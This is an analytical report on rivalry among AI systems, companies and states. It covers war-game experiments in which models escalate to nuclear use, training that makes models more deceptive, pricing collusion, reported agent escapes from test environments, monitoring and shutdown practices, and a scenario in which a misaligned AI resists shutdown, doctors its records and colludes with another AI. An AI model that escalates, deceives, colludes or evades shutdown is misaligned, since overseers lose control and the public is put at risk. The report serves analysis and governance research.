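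GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. Still, the pattern fits Chupilkin's finding that a known end always led to war. A government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

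The game's design encouraged escalation. One leader's profile included a taste for risk, some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and every game produced a winner. Still, escalation was not inevitable. In the only game without nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory.

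*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint with a different method. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

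These results conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games with about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from facing an opponent that also escalates, and from how Payne's game rewarded winning.

The answers collected by Jensen and colleagues were also unstable. The answers matched across all five repetitions on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some repetitions but not others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Both a rival and the government using such an adviser would have trouble predicting its advice.

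Multiple-choice questions may understate how willing models are to make deals. In a small follow-up on arms control, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options. Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Payne's models could send messages but could not sign a verifiable agreement, so neither experiment tested the kind of bargain that keeps real rivals at peace.

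In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the forerunner of this work, Rivera and colleagues had models run several invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models in that experiment escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most had rare outbursts of violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common overall. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences explained one full nuclear attack by writing, "I just want to have peace in the world." Newer models give far better reasons, but Payne's results suggest that better reasoning has not made them much more peaceful.

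### Competing for customers and votes

Competition can also change an AI system without any fighting. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment similar to Christiano's example of trying out messages on a voter. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between competing messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on about a thousand new products, candidates and news stories.

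| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The last two columns count misrepresentation of the product for sales and disinformation for the other tasks. The models had instructions to be truthful throughout. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. They found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more accurate and still won more often.

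The percentages in the paper's summary are relative increases, so they sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and its 26% rise in election disinformation means about 13 more cases per thousand statements. If each further round of training had the same proportional effect, the disinformation rate would double in three rounds, but El and Zou trained only once, so nobody knows whether the rate would keep rising.

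Real people, like the simulated audience, tended to prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches. When El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. A weakness of the design is that lying carried no penalty. In real markets, customers return faulty goods, rivals complain and regulators impose fines, and any of these could make honesty more profitable.

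This experiment comes closer than the war games to showing how a faction could gradually lose control of its AI. A company's managers could make its AI deceive customers more often without anyone intending it, just by keeping the version that sold more. They could easily miss a rise of three misleading pitches per thousand.

### Collusion and loyalty between models

Cooperation between rivals' AI systems can harm people. If two companies can each set a high or a low price and both keep prices high, they both benefit, as two factions do when both hold back, but their customers pay more. Repeated interaction can sustain high prices just as it can sustain restraint, and sellers whose software changes prices many times a day can be almost sure they will face each other again.

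*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple programs, each learning independently by trial and error, settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these programs often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. Fish and colleagues therefore tested language models that nobody had told to collude. These models also kept prices high across differently worded instructions, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

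Most of these experiments used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real competitors may use different models, see different data and care more or less about future profits. Any of these differences could make it harder for them to settle on a common price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) both examine markets in which the agents differ. Sellers may soon become more alike, though. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint for shopping and merchant agents that Anthropic released in September 2026, and companies that build on it would end up with similar agents. Cotra's fear that rival militaries' AI systems might act together also rests on those systems being built alike.

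AI systems with different jobs can also work against the same person. *Institutional AI* cites a simulation in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. The customers lost money although no two parties had agreed on anything, so antitrust law that requires evidence of an agreement would be hard to apply.

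An AI that protected another AI from the people in charge of it would threaten leaders' control more directly. Rehm cites an experiment in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model when they had nothing to lose by doing so. This is evidence against assuming that one company's AI will reliably police another's. It is weaker evidence of an alliance between AI systems, because an ally has to help even when it has something to lose.

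Rehm's own agents showed little loyalty when their survival was at stake. In seven of the eight models, agents were more willing to approve expulsion laws they had proposed when the law removed another agent than when it removed them. One Qwen model voted for its own proposal 85% of the time if it removed another agent and 3% of the time if it removed itself. But a single sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Anyone who writes an agent's instructions, or manages to slip a sentence into them, therefore has a great deal of influence over whose side it takes.

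### Games without human supervisors

In nearly all of these experiments, people write the instructions and then take no further part. The experiments don't include a general who could overrule the AI in the middle of a crisis, or a board that could decide to review its decisions less often. They therefore provide much more evidence about peace between factions than about human control within them. They are also short, lasting from a single question to 40 turns, while gradual disempowerment would happen over years through budgets, promotions and lost skills.

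The models may also recognise the games. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect this is because the game is so common in their training data. A model trained on thousands of pages about nuclear strategy may likewise repeat what strategists write, which may differ from what it would do with real weapons. If it suspects a test, it might behave unusually well to pass, or unusually recklessly because nobody can get hurt. The experiments on contracts, commons and crises also used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026.

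These problems affect comparisons within an experiment less than they affect the raw percentages. If a model is only role-playing, it does so both with and without a deadline, so the difference between the two conditions is informative even if the rate of nuclear use is not. The most useful results are therefore the effects of enforceable contracts and of a king's unlimited power.

An experiment on human control would need human participants. Two teams could compete for several weeks, each supervising AI agents and deciding how much of their work to check. The researchers could then withdraw the agents without warning and see whether either team could still do the work, or even tell what its agents had been doing. The results would also provide real data on the loss of skill that Huang and Vishnoi could only illustrate.

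## How AI companies, states and the public behave now

In 2026 the leading AI companies were running something close to that experiment, with rival teams supervising powerful AI agents under pressure to win. Nobody controlled the conditions, so the causes of what happened are hard to separate. But the stakes were real, and the companies published a good deal about their models, pauses and failures.

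### How close the leading companies are

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The table shows the two leading companies at six points in 2026. The firm changed its tests during the year, so only the last two rows are comparable.

| 2026 | Leading company's best model | Runner-up's best model | Lead |
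|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (50) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (49) | 1 |
| February | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (53) | 4 |
| June | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (60) | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (55) | 5 |
| September | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (53) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (53) | 0 |
| 27 October | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
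| 17 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | 3 |

All three companies held the lead at some point, but none kept a wide lead. Google's position changed most. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that its flagship model was months late and that many people in the industry doubted the company could catch up. At the time, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind two Chinese ones. On 28 October, a day after the October scores in the table, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users had access to the model. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. A government plan based on the September ranking would have been out of date within two months.

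Which model leads also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but below it on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

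According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about eleven weeks earlier. At that pace of about two points a month, Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI equaled about six weeks of progress, and its five-point lead over Google about eleven.

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. In April, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. A company with a large secret lead could look much like its rivals in the public rankings, so the rankings are weak evidence that no company has a decisive advantage.

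### Equal companies and unequal countries

All three of these companies are American. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, measured by the performance of chip clusters, and China had 15%. Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to specialise in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, but they could fall further behind if AI begins to improve itself.

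Chinese companies compete mainly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The gap between their models and the leading ones has varied a lot. In February, the Chinese model GLM-5 was seven points behind the leader, according to The Decoder. In July, Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 three points behind Claude Fable 5. In late October, the gap was 12 points, or about six months at OpenAI's recent pace. Part of that increase may come from changes in the tests, because the October version relied more on private questions, which developers can't train their models to answer.

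A cheap model can matter even when others perform better. A chart that Willison reproduced shows DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, completing test tasks for about three cents each. The models that beat it cost between 14 and 100 times as much. Cheap models that anyone can run spread AI to more users, but they make it harder for any group of leading companies to enforce a limit.

People who object to slowing AI development usually cite fear of China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs and could steal American methods and models. If Chinese companies mostly copy, their progress depends on American progress. That dependence would protect the American lead for a while, but not indefinitely, because Chinese companies also do original research.

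### The call to slow down together

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported that senior executives had signed, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

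Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of a letter said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped write the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

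The letter does not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, because players in either would welcome a binding agreement. The players differ in what they would do if everyone else had already stopped, and no company has been in that position. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement, although the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their general release.

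Axios reported in December that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in September, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported him. Amodei followed with a legislative plan in November, when Britain also proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human control.

Leaders who want a slowdown may also want an advantage from it. Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warnings seriously without letting them entrench American companies or worsen the rivalry with Beijing. A limit that stopped everyone at the current level would favor whoever was ahead, so companies that are behind have a reason to distrust the terms even if the warnings are sincere.

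### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its model development on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays".

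A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Monitors had found a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it fixed the problem. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

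These pauses show that a company can slow down without a treaty. But they followed breaches of OpenAI's own systems, for which it could expect lawsuits, lost customers and government pressure. A company has its own reasons to repair a laboratory that its models can escape from, but much less reason to pause over a danger that would fall mostly on other people or that nobody has yet seen.

OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the framework is voluntary, although European law requires AI companies to have such a policy. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and within days outside testers had ranked the released model. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in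 the meantime, so the release did not clearly break its promise. But the company chose the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

The promise was also conditional. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This resembles the strategy of holding back until the other player races, which can sustain restraint when each side can see what the other is doing. But a company that misjudged a rival's safeguards could abandon its own needlessly.

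### Whether rivals gained from restraint

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The rankings show at most a small setback. OpenAI was level with Anthropic in September, one point behind in late October and three points behind in mid-November. At two points a month, the two pauses together would have set OpenAI back a little under two points if they had delayed all of its work, which they did not.

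The pauses may not have caused even the three-point gap. OpenAI was six points behind Google in February and five behind Anthropic in June, before either pause. Google's rise in the autumn came from models it had been developing for months, so it would probably have happened without the pauses. Customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra may have gone to Anthropic or Google during the seven weeks before its successor appeared, but only sales figures could show how many.

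We can therefore learn little from these pauses about the effects of a long slowdown by one company. A company that falls two points behind in a close race loses some customers. If it paused for a year while its rivals kept improving at the same pace, it would fall about 24 points behind, twice as far as the best Chinese open-weight models were in October. The gap could be larger if its rivals' AI had begun to speed up research. Short pauses also did not interrupt the general pace of releases. Between early September and mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released at least two major models.

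Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", even though, as Segal notes, American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed an open letter urging their employers to resist the military's pressure.

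In this case a powerful customer punished restraint and could buy from other companies. The race models account for the time a careful company loses, but not for the contracts it can lose when a government wants fewer restrictions. The same government could reward restraint by refusing to buy from companies that cut corners.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that good practices spread because other companies want the same recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can work. But he objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing, and that it does not always choose safety over profit. A company in second place can also set a good example, so the recruitment argument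 does not show that Anthropic needs to lead.

Employees' influence may not last. Researchers can demand better practices because companies compete to hire them. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. If AI takes over most of the research too, a thousand staff signatures will have much less influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers in general to lose leverage in this way.

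### Rivals that share information

In November, Pachocki published a graph of how well OpenAI's models had predicted text after the first stage of training, going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki admitted the graph would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki hoped companies would agree not to cross certain limits on this measure until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's equivalent graph on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

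This was a small act of reciprocity between direct competitors. Companies rarely share such data. Such openness can make a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it makes bargains easier in Fearon's account of war. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the companies use the information to agree on limits or only to judge how fast they have to go.

The measure may not be reliable. Kaplan points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could manipulate it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Because it would predict ordinary text badly, the model could comply with the limit.

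The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three of the industry's proposals, and predicted that getting every leading developer to agree would be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published the same month, said companies would need to act together and governments would need to change their incentives.

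### What states can make companies do

American AI companies have far more money than the public programmes that might once have led the field. Segal puts private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do. A state can still seize property, ban exports and imprison people, but it may not know when to use these powers.

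In early December, a dispute arose over AI research into cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in it with the help of AI systems and had told the government. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which handles American code-breaking and communications security, then asked them to pause this research and restrict further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks.

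The agency had to ask the companies, which could decide how to answer. The agency also depended on them to report the discovery, and a company that feared losing control of its research might report less next time. Nobody has reported that the government issued a legal order, so the exchange does not show that the companies could defy one.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps, and would exempt technology that companies had already made public. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

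These rules would give Beijing a say over which Chinese companies share their most valuable work abroad. They would not stop the spread of open-weight models that are already public. If Chinese companies kept their best models private, foreign rivals would find it harder to judge the companies' strength. The controls could therefore increase a state's hold over its companies while making other states less certain about the balance of AI power.

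### Who controls a company

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October, describes a structure that gives public shareholders almost no power. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, held by a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote.

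Public shareholders would therefore lose most votes even if they all agreed. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth in the company, and can do so without giving up this control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust has no end date, though its rules can change.

The structure protects the company from investors who might want it to release models sooner. It would let the founders accept losses during a pause, which a conventional board might find hard to defend. But investors also could not stop the founders from becoming reckless or handing too many decisions to Claude. The Trust could use its power over the board, but its members don't answer to voters either. The arrangement therefore strengthens leaders' control while weakening one form of public control.

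Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own managers recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Such rules can make careless decisions less likely, but they bind a company only as long as its leaders want them to.

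### Whether leaders control their own models

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

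None of these models had refused an order to stop, and Anthropic could still investigate and retrain them. But by Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which is setting goals and reliably achieving them, the company did not have full control during the tests. It wanted a realistic exercise that harmed nobody, but the models prioritized the exercise over the people it might affect. OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly when they broke into other companies to improve a test score.

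The companies published these incidents even though they were embarrassing, which is some evidence that their leaders were trying to keep control. Anthropic had also concluded that, as of July, the risk of misalignment in its models causing a catastrophe was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this claim in October and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

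METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A safety argument that relies on models' limited capabilities gets weaker with every new release, and Anthropic has released several models since July. The review is therefore reassuring about the summer of 2026 but provides little evidence about 2027.

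In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A dangerous model could have kept running for about an hour after detection. By November, the company said its system automatically paused any research model that reached the internet, and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

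Faster shutdown helps only if monitors notice the problem, and monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Suppose a company had to devote a fifth of the resources it could otherwise reinvest to monitoring. Under the simple growth assumption used in the earlier comparison with a welfare-spending faction, it would be only 16% as large as a rival that did no monitoring by the time that rival had grown 10,000-fold. The real disadvantage should be much smaller, since not all of a company's resources go into running models, and monitors that use less computing power may work as well. A rule requiring every company to monitor would remove the disadvantage.

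### Work and lawsuits

People still have considerable economic leverage. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, which is well under 1% of American layoffs in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend.

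The count of job cuts attributed to AI could overstate its effect, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. It could also understate the effect, because companies may use AI to avoid hiring people without dismissing anyone. Direct tests of AI at work are a useful check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result covers one small research organisation, but it is consistent with an economy that still needs human judgement.

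Workers could lose leverage even if unemployment stayed low, because they could keep their jobs while becoming easier to replace. They would then have less power to demand higher wages or refuse orders. Jobs building data centres are also a doubtful source of long-term leverage, because workers lose much of their bargaining power when construction ends.

The public's wealth is now tied to the AI race. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth was in shares. A slowdown that protected people's influence could therefore reduce their savings and give many voters a reason to oppose it.

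People can also use the courts. On 18 November, California announced that it was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. This form of public control does not depend on anyone's labour. Its value depends on whether courts can act before the companies replace the models in question, and whether the companies obey.

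### Elections and conversations

The American elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to influence AI policy, but AI could also affect how they voted. An October poll by AP-NORC found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. In the same poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot question. NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

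Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it. These figures do not show how many votes changed, and conventional advertisements mislead people too.

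Elections could also lose their effect without any deception. If most people want slower AI development and the politicians they elect do nothing, the reason might be lobbying, fear of China or voters who care more about other issues. It would be hard to tell which from one election. If politicians still did nothing after several elections, on an issue that voters ranked highly, that would be better evidence that public control was weakening.

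In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of loss of control in individual lives, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their judgements about what matters, or lead them to act against their own values. In one example, Claude writes an entire message to a user's partner, and the user appears to send it unchanged.

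Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but even at half that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the problem became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This fits the worry that companies competing for customers will build models that flatter them, and it suggests that training models on users' ratings could make the problem worse.

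The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations with one company's product, and could not follow people to see whether they later regretted what they did. Someone who relies on Claude for advice may lose some independence without giving up any political power, and citizens could lose control of their government even if their conversations with chatbots were healthy.

### Measurements that are missing

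Figures on unemployment, market rankings and advertising budgets are easy to find because governments and companies already collected them for other purposes. Evidence of gradual disempowerment would require some different figures.

| Indicator | Sign of lost influence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Falls for years while output grows | Official statistics exist, but other causes can move them |
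| Governments' revenue from AI companies | Approaches the share that oil supplies in Norway or Saudi Arabia | Tax accounts do not separate it |
| Errors that human supervisors catch | Falls as AI makes more decisions | No regular public figures |
| Time an organisation can work without AI | Gets shorter each year | No regular public tests |
| Delay between detecting a problem and stopping a model | Grows, or people lose the power to stop it | OpenAI has published targets, without outside checks on each case |
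| People's wishes about AI and the laws that follow | Diverge over several elections | Polls exist, but the record is too short |

The third row is ambiguous because supervisors who rarely overrule an AI may be trusting a good system or failing to notice a bad one. An organisation could tell the difference by inserting known errors into the AI's work. If supervisors caught 40 of 50 errors one year and 25 of 50 the next, they would have become worse at checking, even if the AI had improved and the organisation's results looked better.

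For the fourth row, a ministry or company could hold a drill like the ones hospitals hold for power cuts, switching off its AI for a day without warning and recording which tasks stopped. The drill would cause less disruption now than later, when more work depended on AI. If it became too disruptive to hold, that would show that the organisation could no longer work without its AI.

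## Scenarios, exercises and expert estimates

Nobody can hold a drill for a world in which AI systems command armies and make treaties with one another, so researchers write scenarios, stories that work out step by step what each party would do next. Some also run exercises in which people play the parties, or estimate how likely each outcome is.

### A close race that ends in a treaty

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, one American company, OpenBrain, dominates the race in the United States. In the ending that Cotra cites, misaligned American and Chinese AI systems cooperate against both governments. In the other ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, is a variation with two main changes: OpenBrain's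 two strongest American rivals are only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive.

In the scenario, China's leading company begins 2027 more than six months behind. These starting positions are close to the autumn 2026 rankings, though the gaps between the American companies were somewhat wider.

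In the story, the companies need revenue, so they release powerful agents early. An agent from one company, NeuroMorph, removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress orders the companies to hand over their models for security tests, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Another company, OpenBrain, uses 3%. OpenBrain's Agent-4 develops its own goals, expects its makers to find out, and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

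The Chinese company already relies on its own misaligned AI, later called Deep-2, to run most of its research. Deep-2 secretly contacts the stolen copy, and the two form an alliance. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so the alliance lasts. They also mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout the company's work, which makes it harder for either to leave the alliance.

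Meanwhile, NeuroMorph merges into the third American company, Elaris Labs, and the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 is more capable, has edited its own records and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the human experts find the results ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In Mohseni's model, rival factions could supply each other with monitors, but in Veld's story such a monitor has trouble convincing people even though it is right.

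Agent-4 survives in hidden copies, publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries begin using it, and many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect America's greater computing power to soon put Elara-3 too far ahead for them to catch, so they offer it a deal.

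Under the deal, Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government trusts it.

The deal has a commitment problem, since whoever became stronger later could break it. Governments first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both by looking. Factories then spend most of a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three systems design together. Consensus-1 enforces a public arms control treaty and the division of space, which only the three systems and the most senior American officials know about.

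The arrangement keeps the peace, but few humans control it. Chinese leaders sign what they believe is an arms treaty, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow them. American leaders approve the real deal, but Elara-3 negotiated it and advised them to accept. No electorate has a say. The people who benefit do so because Elara-3 happens to be aligned.

### Whether the price makes sense

Veld accepts that Agent-4 and Deep-2 ask for more than their strength would justify. Suppose all of space is worth 100, and Elara-3 and the United States would win a war 90% of the time. War is then worth 90 minus the damage to them, and the deal is worth 25. They should accept the deal only if they value the damage at more than 65.

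That could be reasonable if a war would kill much of humanity. People may also have little use for extra galaxies. If a quarter of space were worth 95% as much to them as all of it, they would prefer the deal even to a war that did no damage. Veld relies on both reasons, describing Elara-3 as averse to risk and to killing.

The other two systems care much more about quantity, so a 10% chance of everything is worth only about 10% of space to them, and they would have gained from any offer above that. Elara-3 gave them 75%, and a tougher negotiator who knew their estimate might have kept most of the difference. Both sides could therefore plausibly prefer this bargain to war, but the scenario gives little reason to expect this particular split.

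### What a writer has to fill in

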